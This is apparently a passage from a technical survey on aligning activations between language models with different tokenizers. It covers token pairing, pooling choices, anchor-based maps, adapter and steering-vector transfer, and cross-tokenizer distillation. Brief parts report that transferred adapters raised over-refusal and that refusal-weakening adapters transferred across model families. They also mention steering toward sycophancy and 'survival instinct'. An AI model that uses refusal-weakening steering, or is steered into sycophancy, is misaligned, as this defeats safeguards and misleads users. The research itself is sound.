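A one-to-one window contains one token from each model, so the two percentages in a row differ only because the models use different numbers of tokens. In the first row, Qwen uses about 9% more tokens than Llama for the same answers, presumably because it uses a separate token for each digit. The percentages in the last two columns are about as high as the comparable 85% to 87% for web text, or higher. They should be somewhat higher, because only two tokenizers have to match here.

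Vocabulary overlap is a poor predictor of coverage. Granite and Phi, made by IBM and Microsoft, share the fewest token strings but have the highest coverage. Overlap gives a token that occurs once in a million words the same weight as the token for "the", so the tokenizers can differ in thousands of rare strings without affecting many positions in real text. Hou and colleagues pool mathematics and code, so coverage on code alone could differ.

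For other languages, there are recorded failures but no coverage rates. Ognev and colleagues limit their claims to English. Khmer and Lao caused most of their failures even though their corpus contains very little of either, which suggests that a corpus in those languages would align much worse. Two of the eight failures when pairing Llama with Qwen were Korean texts, but the number of Korean texts in the sample is unknown, so we can't calculate a rate for Korean.

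### What a high coverage figure shows

High coverage means that there are many positions where both models have read the same text. It doesn't measure whether their activations at those positions contain the same information. Ognev and colleagues calculated coverage from the tokenizers alone, without running any model, so a network with random weights and Llama's tokenizer would have the same coverage as Llama. Two models that share a tokenizer have full coverage, but the same-family maps of Chen and colleagues still raised the receiving model's loss.

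Even when the text matches perfectly, the paired activations can differ greatly in length. Jiralerspong and Bricken found activations in Qwen up to ten times as long as the median, especially at the first token. If the other model begins every text with a special token, which the algorithm skips, its first word comes after that token and probably has an ordinary activation. The outlier would then have a large influence on a least-squares map. Jiralerspong and Bricken excluded any activation more than twice as long as the median from the training loss, and a similar filter would probably help anyone fitting a map to text-matched pairs.

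Higher coverage isn't always more useful either. Hou and colleagues first trained their students only on one-to-one windows and then added the remaining windows, which brought coverage to 100%. They tried six weights for the added windows on each of the three pairs of models, and accuracy fell in all 18 cases, by 0.27 to 1.20 percentage points. The added loss compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the whole window, and this method of comparison may have caused the drop, rather than the windows themselves. Fitting a map to activations is also a different task, and nobody seems to have compared a map fitted only to one-to-one windows with one fitted to all windows.

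## Choosing one vector for a span of several tokens

When a window is one token in one model and several in the other, a pair still needs one vector from each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken take the activation at the last token, while *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* averages activations over the window. The choice affects few pairs in ordinary English, because most windows are a single token in every model (93% in the web text of Ognev and colleagues), and both methods then give the same vector. The choice matters more for names, numbers and rare words, which tokenizers often split.

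### The options

Let x₁, …, xₙ be one model's activations at the n tokens of a window, in reading order.

| Option | Vector for the window |
|---|---|
| Last token | xₙ |
| First token | x₁ |
| Mean | (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n |
| Weighted average | w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where the weights sum to 1 |
| Concatenation | [x₁; …; xₙ], the activations placed end to end |

The weights can depend on the tokens. *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection* (2023) describes a scheme that gives more weight to tokens found in few documents, because a plain mean gives every token equal weight, however informative it is. A small neural network can also learn the weights, as in some distillation methods.

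Concatenating the activations discards nothing, but the length of the result depends on n, and a matrix needs inputs of a fixed length. The length can be fixed by concatenating only the last two activations, with zeros in place of the first when a window has one token. The map then computes W₁xₙ₋₁ + W₂xₙ + b. Setting W₁ to zero gives the last-token map, so the best fit to the training pairs can't be worse than with the last token alone. But this map has twice as many weights to estimate, and concatenation only helps on the source side, since the target model takes one vector at each position.

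### Last token and mean for "1989"

In the invented example, the target has a single activation y at " 1989", and the source has x₁ at "198" and x₂ at "9". The last-token pair is (x₂, y), where both models have read "In 1989". The mean pair is ((x₁ + x₂)/2, y). Half of its source vector comes from x₁, where the model has read only "In 198" and the year could still be 1980 or 1985.

An affine map f sends the average of two vectors to the average of their images:

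f((x₁ + x₂)/2) = (f(x₁) + f(x₂))/2.

Suppose f is exactly right at last tokens, so f(x₂) = y. Its squared error on the mean pair is then ‖f(x₁) − y‖²/4. Least squares can reduce that error only by moving f away from the map that was right for last tokens.

The mean also depends on which tokens are included in the window. The source's separate space token lies between the same two shared boundaries as "198" and "9". If it is included, only one of the three averaged vectors is computed from the whole year, rather than one of two. The last-token pair is the same either way.

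If the target model splits the span into several tokens, the mean of its activations over those tokens is a vector that it never computes at any position. A map that reproduces this mean perfectly could still give the target's later layers an input unlike those they normally receive.

### Evidence that words come together at the last token

At the last token, the model can attend to the whole word, but the activation there may not represent the whole word. The model could keep information about an earlier token, such as "198", at that token's position and retrieve it when needed. However, two studies from 2024 suggest that models combine the pieces of words and names at the last token.

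In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that closely resembles the pairing problem. They split words that Llama-2-7B normally reads as one token, such as "cats", into two to five pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they found the entry in the model's embedding table that best matched the activation at the last piece. This entry was the original word in more than 80% of cases at layer 15, and in at least one layer for 93% of the words.

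This shows that the word's identity is present, but the activation may still differ from the one the model computes for the unsplit word. Another of their tests suggests that it does. Llama-2-7B named a country's capital correctly 95% of the time when the country's name was one token, and 88% of the time when they split the name in two. Splitting therefore lowered accuracy even within one model, although these splits are unnatural and may exaggerate the effect.

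For words that the tokenizer actually splits, the researchers copied the last token's activation into a new prompt to have the model repeat the word twice. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated the right word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's activation led the model to repeat the word correctly. The last token's activation may be a poor choice for pairing those words, though the repetition test could also miss words that the model does represent.

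Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether a simple classifier could use activations to tell 10,000 real words from nonsense made of shuffled tokens. It was 89% accurate on the last token but only 61% accurate on the second-to-last token of words with at least three tokens. Guessing would give 50%.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of mixed text to identify the current token and its neighbours from an activation in Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B. They then tested the Llama-2-7B probes on the last tokens of names in 5,063 factual statements and on 80,606 last tokens of multi-token words from Wikipedia. At these positions, accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers, but it did not fall this way at earlier tokens of the same names. They suggest that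 the model overwrites the individual tokens as it forms a representation of the whole name or word.

The two findings are compatible if the information about the tokens changes form instead of disappearing, which is likely because a model can hardly repeat a word from a vector that has lost all trace of its tokens. The probes learned how activations usually encode nearby tokens, and the merged word is probably encoded differently. This would help cross-family pairs. In the target model, " 1989" is a single token and "198" is never encoded separately, so the source activation would become more like the target activation as traces of the split fade.

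The effect holds on average but doesn't reliably identify individual words. When Feucht and colleagues used it to list the words that a model treats as units, they recovered under 2% of the multi-token words in their texts for Llama-2-7B and about 0.1% for Llama-3-8B. They tested only Llama models, but Kaplan and colleagues saw similar trends in Mistral-7B and Yi-6B. Both studies are mainly about words and names, so a year split into "198" and "9" may behave differently.

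### The case for averaging

The best evidence for averaging comes from models that read in both directions. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, compared nine ways of combining a word's tokens in two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. They trained small classifiers on the combined vectors from layer 6, in nine languages. The classifiers predicted grammatical features such as case and gender, parts of speech, or whether a word belongs to a name. Counting the results in their tables for the mean and the last token gives:

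| Task | Comparisons | Mean better | Last token better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical features | 28 | 9 | 17 | 2 |
| Parts of speech | 18 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Names | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The mean's advantage is consistent but small, at most 1.2 percentage points for parts of speech and 1.6 for names. Many words are a single token, which hides part of the difference. For grammatical features, the last token is sometimes better by a much larger margin. For the gender of Czech adjectives in mBERT, the last token scored 77.1% and the mean 63.0%, probably because the ending carries the gender. When a small network learned the weights for these tasks, it gave the largest weight to the last token in more than 80% of cases.

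These results probably don't carry over well to left-to-right models. In mBERT, each token's vector can depend on the whole sentence, so the vector for the first piece of a word may already contain information about its ending. Averaging therefore combines vectors that can all depend on the same text. In a left-to-right model, every vector except the last is computed from only part of the word. The last token's advantage on word endings should still carry over, since the last token contains the ending in both kinds of model, but the mean's small advantage on names may not. This argument is based on how the models work, and a direct comparison in left-to-right models would be better evidence.

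The tasks also differ, because a classifier can use any information in the averaged vector, while an affine map has to reproduce a particular target activation.

### How the choice changes with depth

Before the first layer, the source's vector at "9" is only the embedding of "9" and contains nothing about "198". The mean includes both pieces, so it has more information at this stage. The last token's vector usually gains the missing information within the first few layers. Kaplan and colleagues measured attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, in 5,571 two-token words. The second token attended heavily to the first in the first two or three layers, after which this attention fell by up to about 90%. Most words could be read from their last token's vector after three to five of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, although some took up to 15.

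Even in the earliest layers, an average of a word's pieces is a weak substitute for the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues added new single-token entries for multi-token words to Llama-2-7B's vocabulary. On English Wikipedia text, the model predicted the new tokens correctly 17.1% of the time when the entries were built from last-token activations, and 7.1% when they were averages of the pieces' embeddings. On Arabic text, the figures were 40.2% and 11.7%. The averages used embedding-table entries, which contain no context, so the comparison is little evidence about averages from deeper layers.

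In its late layers, the source model predicts another digit at "198", and at "9" it predicts what follows the year, as the target model does at " 1989". Averaging the source model's vectors for "198" and "9" would mix the two predictions.

Long windows make the problem worse. If a tokenizer splits a 17-digit number into single digits and the window covers them all, each vector is computed from nine of the digits on average, and only the last is computed from all 17.

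The last token therefore looks like the better choice from about layer 5 onwards in models of this size. The mean may do better in the first two or three layers, but mapping from a slightly later layer would avoid the need for it.

### One vector for the whole prompt

The largest possible span is the whole text. By the last token, both models have processed all of it, wherever their tokens end, so their last-token vectors can be paired without comparing offsets or decoding tokens. Averaging over the whole prompt would include early vectors that reflect only the first word or two. *KV-Embedding* (2026) addresses this by rerouting a model's internal states so that every token has access to the full text. It scores up to 10% higher on text-embedding tests than earlier methods that need no training.

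Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Command-V*, pair the last prompt token. Their method moves an adapter, a small trained addition that changes a model's behaviour, from a donor model to a recipient. It maps the recipient's activation h into the donor's space, computes the change Δ that the adapter would make there, and maps the change back:

h + C_back(Δ(C_there(h))).

The two matrices C are fitted by least squares on 1,030 varied user requests, each of which gives one pair of activations at each matched pair of layers. The adapters also act only on the last tokens of the prompt, so the method applies the matrices at the same kind of position where it fitted them.

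There are only 1,030 training pairs, and the models have between 2,048 and 4,096 dimensions, so there are fewer pairs than unknowns. With 4,096 dimensions, there is about one pair for every four unknowns, compared with more than 400 pairs per unknown for Gorbett and Jana. Least squares can then usually fit every training pair exactly, so the training error is uninformative. The pseudoinverse solution also discards any part of a new activation that isn't a linear combination of the training activations, which leaves out at least 3,066 of the 4,096 dimensions.

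Despite this, the adapters transferred well between two Llama models. One test used an adapter that strengthens refusal of harmful requests. It measured attack success, the share of 2,000 adversarial prompts that got an unsafe answer, and over-refusal, the share of 221 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused.

| Recipient | Measure | Unchanged | Own adapter | Transferred adapter |
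|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success | 36.9% | 28.6% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Over-refusal | 1.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Attack success | 31.3% | 12.2% | 16.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Over-refusal | 3.2% | 8.6% | 14.5% |

The transferred adapter beat the 8B model's own adapter on attacks, but it also made both models refuse more harmless prompts. Adapters for step-by-step reasoning, also transferred within model families, improved arithmetic, but some models followed the requested answer format less often. The 2025 abstract claimed that the method "matches or exceeds" direct finetuning, while the conference version (Wang and colleagues, 2026) claims only that it matches direct finetuning.

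Refusal and reasoning transferred less well between dissimilar architectures, although adapters that weaken refusal often worked across families. Real differences between the models or the small number of training pairs could explain the weaker transfer. Mismatched tokens in those pairs can't explain it, because both models had processed the same complete prompt. Tokenizers may still have caused problems in the output. Models sometimes produced confused text after the transfer, which Wang and colleagues suspect came from tokenizer mismatch and approximation error. Because of this, they replaced a special thinking marker in the reasoning data with ordinary words.

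### Transferring concept vectors

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang et al., 2025) also uses one vector per text, apparently from the last token. The paper transfers steering vectors for eleven concepts, such as happiness and sycophancy, between Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B. Each concept has 128 to 1,000 texts. For seven of the concepts, the steering vector is the average difference between activations for texts that show the concept and activations for texts that don't.

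In the main experiment, each map was fitted on the same texts that defined the concept. The transferred vectors worked about as well as the target model's own vectors. For the concept of survival instinct in Llama-2-7B, the model's own vector raised the probability of the matching answer from 33.86% to 60.00%, and the transferred vectors raised it to 59.95% and 59.97%.

Such close agreement is almost guaranteed for the seven concepts based on average differences. Each concept has at most 2,000 texts, fewer than the models have dimensions, so least squares can usually fit every target activation exactly. The mapping then also reproduces the average differences between those activations, so the "transferred" vector is the target model's own vector.

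Fitting the map on texts about a different concept is a better test of whether it generalises. Huang and colleagues report 17 failures in 216 cases, but their table contains 108 transferred results, of which 22 are worse than no steering. With maps fitted on the concept's own texts, 10 of 108 are worse. For happiness, the average score over the six transfers was 8.4 out of 10 with the concept's own texts and 6.3 with other texts, against 5.0 without steering. Random matrices gave probabilities near 50% on two-choice questions, about the same as guessing. Some of the map therefore generalises beyond the texts used to fit it, but much less than the main results suggest.

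Jiralerspong and Bricken transferred concept vectors with token-level pairs instead. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs and used its features to translate a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen. Qwen's answers became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama's. Their evidence is a set of example answers, so it can't be compared directly with Huang and colleagues' scores.

### What is lost with one pair per text

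In a left-to-right model, later text doesn't affect an activation, so a pair taken at a shared boundary is the same pair you would get at the end of a text that stopped there. Using only the end of each text gives far fewer pairs than using every shared boundary, and they are no cleaner. With one pair per question, Gorbett and Jana would have had 4,000 pairs instead of 1.55 million.

The end of a prompt is also an unusual position, because the model is about to start its answer. With a chat template, the last token may belong to the template rather than the user's text. Training pairs from this position suit a map like Command-V's, which only acts there. Steering with a concept vector doesn't test the map at individual positions either, even when the vector is added at every token, because the vector is a single direction. A map that has to convert mid-sentence activations needs training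 pairs from those positions.

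## Shared tokens as anchors

All the pairs so far came from running both models on text. Researchers can also take pairs from the models' vocabularies, which usually share thousands of token strings. Goddard and Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, count about 71,000 strings shared by Llama 3 and Mistral NeMo, and about 110,000 shared by Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. A shared string can serve as an anchor, a correspondence that researchers treat as known.

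Anchors can pair vocabulary entries, in which case each shared string gives one pair, consisting of the two models' embeddings for it. They can also pair occurrences in running text, using activations only from one-to-one windows.

| | Pairing entries | Pairing occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| What each pair contains | Two embeddings | Two activations from chosen layers |
| Pairs from the word "the" | One | One for every time it occurs |
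| Context | None | All the text up to that point |
| Number of pairs | At most the size of the smaller vocabulary | As many as the text provides |

A token that is in both vocabularies may still be unmatched in running text. In the invented example, both tokenizers could have an entry for "9", which would give one pair of embeddings. But only the source tokenizer uses that token in "1989", so this occurrence of "9" has no matching target token.

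### What embeddings leave out

The residual stream starts as the token's embedding, so a map between two embedding tables is close to a map between activations before the first layer. The embedding of " bank" is the same after "river" as after "savings", but each layer adds information about the surrounding text, and the data used to fit a map on embeddings contain none of that information. If a direction in the residual stream encodes a paragraph's topic, and embeddings hardly vary along it, least squares has almost no data to determine where the map should send that direction.

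A model also has a table of unembeddings, with one vector for each vocabulary entry. In some models, this is the same as the embedding table. To predict the next token, the model computes the dot product of its final activation with each unembedding. A map between two models' unembedding tables is therefore most relevant near the last layer, although it too is fitted without any text.

### Least squares between two tables

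The basic method is the least-squares fit from the first section, with the embeddings of the shared strings as the rows of A and B. When two models share a vocabulary, every vocabulary entry gives a pair. *As Good as New* (2020) used all 50,000 entries in GPT-2's vocabulary to map between the small and medium models. It compared ordinary least squares with a weighted sum of nearest neighbours and with orthogonal Procrustes, which allows only rotations and reflections. Procrustes has about half as many free parameters as least squares, but it needs embeddings of the same dimension in both models, as *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out.

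Xu, Lu and Zhang (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Different Vocabularies for LLM Ensemble*, applied this to chat models with different tokenizers. Their method, EVA, takes the embedding tables E^Q and E^P of two models and looks for the matrix U that minimises

Σᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ ‖E^Q_i U − E^P_j‖²,

where Dᵢⱼ is 1 if entry i of model Q and entry j of model P are the same string, and 0 otherwise. They solve it with an existing tool that normalizes the embeddings and fits an orthogonal map. They then match every token of Q, shared or not, to the most similar tokens of P, which lets them average the two models' next-token predictions. Averaging four models this way beat the best single model on all eight of their tasks.

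Between Llama 2 and Baichuan 2, about 82% of Llama's vocabulary got a meaningful match, such as "use" with "uses", "utilize" or a Chinese translation. That figure includes exact matches like "your" with "your", which make up about 44% of the vocabulary. Many of these were presumably anchors used to fit the map. Without the exact matches, the rate is about 69%.

### Words that take several tokens

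The method can use more anchors if they are words instead of tokens. Williams and Kolter (2024), in *FUSE-ing Language Models*, start from two models with the same tokenizer and embedding tables V₁ and V₂. They convert embeddings E₁ with

E₂ ≈ E₁V₁⁺V₂,

which is the least-squares map again. When the tokenizers differ, they treat each stretch of text between spaces as one unit. They stack the embeddings of its tokens into a block, pad the block with zeros, and compute the same product with a form of multiplication defined for three-dimensional arrays. "Kowalski" then counts as a single anchor even though the tokenizers in the example cut it in different places.

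FUSE has separate maps for words of one, two, three and four tokens, each fitted on 16,384 random words from Wikipedia text. It uses a random matrix for words with more tokens. Williams and Kolter expect such words to be rare, since the Llama tokenizer splits 97.6% of the words in a collection of books into at most four tokens. The approach depends on spaces between words, so it would not apply directly to Chinese or Thai.

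FUSE searches for a text that scores well under several models at once. To score a candidate, it decodes the tokens and tokenizes the text again for each model, which is exact. It uses the map only to convert gradients, which indicate how to change the text, and never feeds a mapped embedding into the second model.

The test was captioning images with GPT-2 and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. On a standard set of photographs, FUSE scored 9.15 on SPICE, a measure of caption quality, against 5.50 for the best earlier method that needed no training on captions. It did worse than that method on BLEU-4, which counts matching four-word sequences (1.59 against 2.60). These results are weak evidence about the map's accuracy. The search uses the gradient and GPT-2's probabilities to shortlist 512 candidate tokens, then computes the real score of each, so even a rough gradient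 might be enough.

### Moving steering vectors with an unembedding map

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, used a map between vocabulary entries in the middle of a model. Their method, Emb2Emb, takes the unembeddings of 100,000 random tokens in both models and fits a matrix A by least squares. (GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens, so there they presumably used all of them.) It then adds the mapped steering vector v to the target's residual stream at a chosen layer, scaled by a factor α:

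h^ℓ = h^(ℓ−1) + f_ℓ(h^(ℓ−1)) + αAv.

Vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 were used to steer the 8-billion-parameter version, for behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal. In most cases, the probability of the answer matching the behaviour changed with the steering strength α much as it did with the model's own vector. Transferred vectors also reduced toxicity in GPT-2 models, usually about as much as the models' own vectors did.

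It isn't obvious that a map fitted on unembeddings should work on activations. A final activation h affects the output only through its dot products with the unembeddings u. If the target's unembeddings are Au, the converted activation h′ gives the same scores when h′·Au = h·u for every token, which requires Aᵀh′ = h. Emb2Emb uses h′ = Ah, and this satisfies the condition only if AᵀA is the identity, in other words if A preserves lengths and angles. (A constant factor does no harm, because α can absorb it.)

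Lee and colleagues give some reason to expect this. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair among 20,000 tokens and found that these similarities usually correlate strongly between models in the same family. The exceptions were Gemma 2 and the input embeddings of the larger Llama 3 models, though the unembeddings of those Llama models did correlate strongly. Identical strings are therefore not always good anchors, even when the models share a tokenizer.

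All of these experiments were within families that share a tokenizer, so they don't show whether Emb2Emb works across tokenizers. It would be easy to fit A on the strings that two families share, but it is an open question whether steering would still work.

### Counterparts for tokens that only one model has

A token that only one vocabulary contains has no partner, but anchors can help to construct one. Goddard and Neto do this to give a model a new tokenizer without retraining it. Suppose token t exists only in the donor, the model that supplies the tokenizer. They approximate its donor embedding by a combination of at most k anchors and reuse the coefficients in the base model, which receives the tokenizer:

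e_t(donor) ≈ Σⱼ αⱼ eⱼ(donor), so e_t(new) = Σⱼ αⱼ eⱼ(base).

Orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy search, picks the anchors one at a time, and Goddard and Neto recommend k = 64 anchors. The method transfers only the coefficients, so the embeddings can have different lengths in the two models. This transfer is valid if some linear map relates the two embedding tables, since a linear map sends a combination of vectors to the same combination of their images. When Mistral NeMo received Llama 3's vocabulary, its MMLU score fell only from 64.5% to 62.2%. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used the method to give three Qwen3 models a Portuguese tokenizer.

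*TokAlign* (Li, Zhang and Zong, 2025) matches tokens across vocabularies without using either model's internals. It tokenizes a billion-token corpus of multilingual text, code and mathematics with both tokenizers, then computes GloVe vectors from each version. These vectors summarize how often tokens occur near each other. It matches each shared token to itself, and every other token i in one vocabulary to the token j in the other with the highest cosine similarity, cos(gᵢ, gⱼ).

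Li and colleagues tested the matches by replacing the vocabulary of Pythia-1B with Qwen2's and copying each new token's embedding from its match. The resulting model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, averaged 120 over 13 languages. The next best method averaged 340 and the original model 8.2, so the new model was still unusable at that point. In other experiments with several tokenizers, 5,000 steps of training brought models back to 98% of their original benchmark scores on average.

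These matches could add pairs to a map between embedding tables, but they can't create pairs in running text. If one model reads "use" where the other reads "utilize", the two have read different texts, even though the words may be close in meaning.

### Relative representations

*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) introduced a way to compare models without fitting any matrix. It describes each vector x by its cosine similarities to a list of m anchors:

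r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, a_m)).

Each model uses its own vectors for the anchors. If one model's space is a rotated, reflected or rescaled copy of the other's, a token's cosines with the anchors are the same in both. An affine map can also shift the space or stretch it in some directions, and either would change the cosines.

The anchors have to be parallel, meaning that aₖ stands for the same thing in both models, so only the anchors need to be paired. *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations* (2023) proposes an optimization method that finds more anchors from a small known set. There also have to be enough anchors, because with fewer anchors than dimensions, vectors pointing in different directions can have the same description. The length of x is lost regardless of the number of anchors.

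Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Learning for Heterogeneous Large Language Models with Deep Parallel Collaboration*, tested the idea on language models with different vocabularies. Their six models share 18,000 token strings. The method combines two models' predictions by averaging the relative representations of all tokens, weighted by the probability each model gives them, and translating the result back into one model's vocabulary. The combination beat the better model by 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points on six benchmarks, and it worked best with every shared token as an anchor.

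Many tokens are poorly described by their anchors. Huang, Feng and colleagues found that over 30% of tokens have a cosine similarity below 0.3 even to their nearest neighbour. They rescale each description so that its entries add up to 1. Without this step, a gain of 2.4 points on MMLU questions became a loss of 0.5.

Some shared tokens are bad anchors. Lee and colleagues found tokens whose embeddings have entirely different neighbours in two models, and suspect that these tokens hardly ever appeared in the training data. Their embeddings would then be close to their random initial values. It seems sensible to leave such tokens out.

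Relative representations could help TokAlign in particular, because separately trained GloVe vectors normally have different coordinate systems, which makes cosine similarities between them hard to interpret. When Li and colleagues converted the vectors using 300 shared tokens as anchors, average benchmark scores rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Since the gain was so small, the original vectors must already have been somewhat comparable.

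To use relative representations for activations from the middle of a text, a researcher would also need anchors from the middle of a text, and so would first have to find token boundaries that both tokenizers share.

### Fitting a map with no pairs

Known pairs are sometimes unnecessary. *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (2018) looks for the matching between two languages' words that makes the similarities between words in one language agree best with those in the other. For large vocabularies this takes too much computation, so the method matches only a subset of the words and fits an orthogonal map to the result. A newer method, vec2vec (2025), translates embeddings of whole texts, also without known pairs.

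Unpaired fitting seems to be untested on residual stream activations at single token positions. These would be harder to match than word embeddings, because the same word has a different activation in every context and there is no fixed list of items to match. There is also less reason to try, since anyone who can run both models can give them the same text and get millions of reliable pairs from the offsets.

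### Which tokens the anchors leave out

Shared tokens overrepresent common English words, which are single tokens in almost every vocabulary. Tokenizers often split rare names, long numbers and words in other scripts differently, so a map fitted on anchors is trained on few examples of these, and testing it on anchors can't show whether it works for them.

Filtering can discard most of the candidate pairs. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), which maps between the embeddings of a French and an English model, started with 715 pairs of translated words. Only 242 remained after filtering, partly because each word had to be a single token in its own model. The 48 pairs held out for testing had passed the same filter.

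A test on ordinary English may also miss the problem. When Goddard and Neto gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model Qwen's tokenizer, one of their baselines set the embedding of every unshared token to zero. The model scored 36.40% on MMLU, compared with 36.73% before the change. Reconstructing those embeddings from anchors also gave 36.40%, so MMLU doesn't measure how well a method handles unshared tokens.

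Arithmetic was different. This table gives their results on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with embeddings reconstructed from anchors:

| Model | New tokenizer | Digits per number token, before and after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Llama 3 | 1, then up to 3 | 55.9% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 1B | Qwen 2.5 | Up to 3, then 1 | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral NeMo | 1, then 1 | 82.6% | about 78% |

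Goddard and Neto suggest that accuracy collapses because number tokens without a counterpart have to be built from unsuitable anchors. That explanation fits Mistral NeMo, which needed about 1,100 new tokens for two- and three-digit numbers, but not the Llama model, whose vocabulary already contains all ten digits. The digits kept their original embeddings, and the zero-vector baseline had the same accuracy of 1.4%.

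A better explanation for Llama is that the anchors themselves are misleading. Llama has learned to read "9" as a whole number or as the end of a longer one, but with Qwen's tokenizer it has to read "9" as one digit in a series. This is only weak evidence, because the Llama model could barely solve these problems to begin with.

Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of the same pattern. They checked 300 tokens per task by hand and judged about 95% of the matches correct on average, compared with 82% for the whole vocabulary, presumably because models mostly produce common tokens. The rate was 98% to 99% on general-knowledge questions and 91% to 93% on arithmetic.

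Pairing occurrences reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. At the word after "Kowalski", both models have already processed the name, so a one-to-one window there includes an example of a rare name in the context. But the map lacks examples at the name itself, where a model has to combine several pieces into one word. This gap is probably largest in the early layers, before the models have combined the pieces. Common words also dominate the fit, because "the" and the comma supply a pair every time they occur.

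A researcher can measure the bias directly:

1. Fit a map on the one-to-one windows of some training text.
2. On other text, compute explained variance separately for one-to-one windows and for all other windows, using the last token of each window.
3. Fit a second map on the same number of pairs, half of them from the other windows, and score it on the same two groups.

The third step is necessary because a low score on the other windows could mean that rare names are hard for any map. If the second map does much better on those windows, the choice of training pairs was the cause. If both maps do equally badly, the models may differ there, or an affine map may be too simple. English web text has few windows that aren't one-to-one, so the test text should contain plenty of numbers and non-Latin scripts, with a separate score for each. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

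## Alignment methods from cross-tokenizer distillation

Distillation trains one language model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. At each token position, the teacher assigns every entry of its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. With a shared tokenizer, the loss is a sum over positions,

Σᵢ D(pᵢ, qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two models' distributions at position i. D measures how far apart they are, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

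This sum doesn't work when the tokenizers differ, because position i no longer marks the same place in the text for both models and the two distributions are over different vocabularies. Distillation across model families has to deal with both problems, but pairing activations involves only the first, because an activation has no entries for particular tokens and the affine map converts one model's coordinates into the other's.

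Distillation work on matching vocabulary entries is therefore irrelevant here. *FuseChat* (2024) matches entries using statistics on how tokens line up in the training data, which worked better than matching them by spelling. *Probabilistic Token Alignment for Large Language Model Fusion* (2025) also takes the models' scores for the tokens into account. The rules for matching positions are more useful, because each could also produce activation pairs.

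### Edit distance between tokens

FuseLLM, the method in *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models* (2024), matches tokens that have similar spelling. It measures similarity by edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one token into the other. FuseLLM can match "get" in one model with "gets" in the other because they are one edit apart, whereas an older method left positions unmatched where the tokens differed.

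Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Cross-Tokenizer Knowledge Distillation with Contextual Dynamical Mapping*, describe the algorithm as dynamic time warping. It walks through both token lists from start to end, moving forward by one token in either list or in both at each step. Every pair of tokens it visits costs c(i, j), their edit distance. The cheapest route to tokens i and j costs

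D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min{ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) }.

On "In 1989 Kowalski", the cheapest route costs 12 edits and gives these matches:

| Source token | Target token | Edit distance | End offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In" | "In" | 0 | 2 and 2 |
| " " | "In" | 2 | 3 and 2 |
| "198" | " 1989" | 2 | 6 and 7 |
| "9" | " 1989" | 4 | 7 and 7 |
| " Kow" | " Kowal" | 2 | 11 and 13 |
| "alski" | "ski" | 2 | 16 and 16 |

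Only three of the six matches pair activations computed from the same text. The space should be matched with " 1989", but turning it into " 1989" takes four edits, while turning it into "In" takes only two. Keeping only the last source token for each target token leaves four pairs, two of which are wrong.

Edit distance solves a harder problem than necessary. Both token lists spell the same text, so the end offsets already show where they meet.

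### Weighting the distance by context

Chen, Liu and colleagues noticed that edit distance sometimes produces nonsensical matches. In their example, one tokenizer splits "apple" into "appl" and "e", and edit distance matches the "e" with a nearby "a" (one edit away) instead of "apple" (four edits away).

Their method, Contextual Dynamic Mapping (CDM), multiplies each edit distance by a weight for each of the two tokens. The weight depends on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's prediction is at that position:

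w = C · (1 + sigmoid(φ(H))),

where H is the entropy, φ rescales it to between 0 and 1, and C is a constant. They expect "a" and "e" to have high entropy and "apple" a low one, which would make "apple" the closer match for "e".

The formula can't do this. The sigmoid of a number between 0 and 1 lies between 0.50 and 0.73, so no weight exceeds another by more than about 15%, and a distance of four edits stays well above a distance of one. For the same reason, the weights can't move the space in the invented example from "In" to " 1989". They could still change which of two routes is chosen when the two are nearly tied. The code may also differ from the published formula.

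CDM beat the edit-distance method on instruction-following tests for all three student models, for example by 23.6 to 22.6 with Gemma-2-2B. But it also matches vocabulary entries differently, so the gain may not come from how it aligns positions at all.

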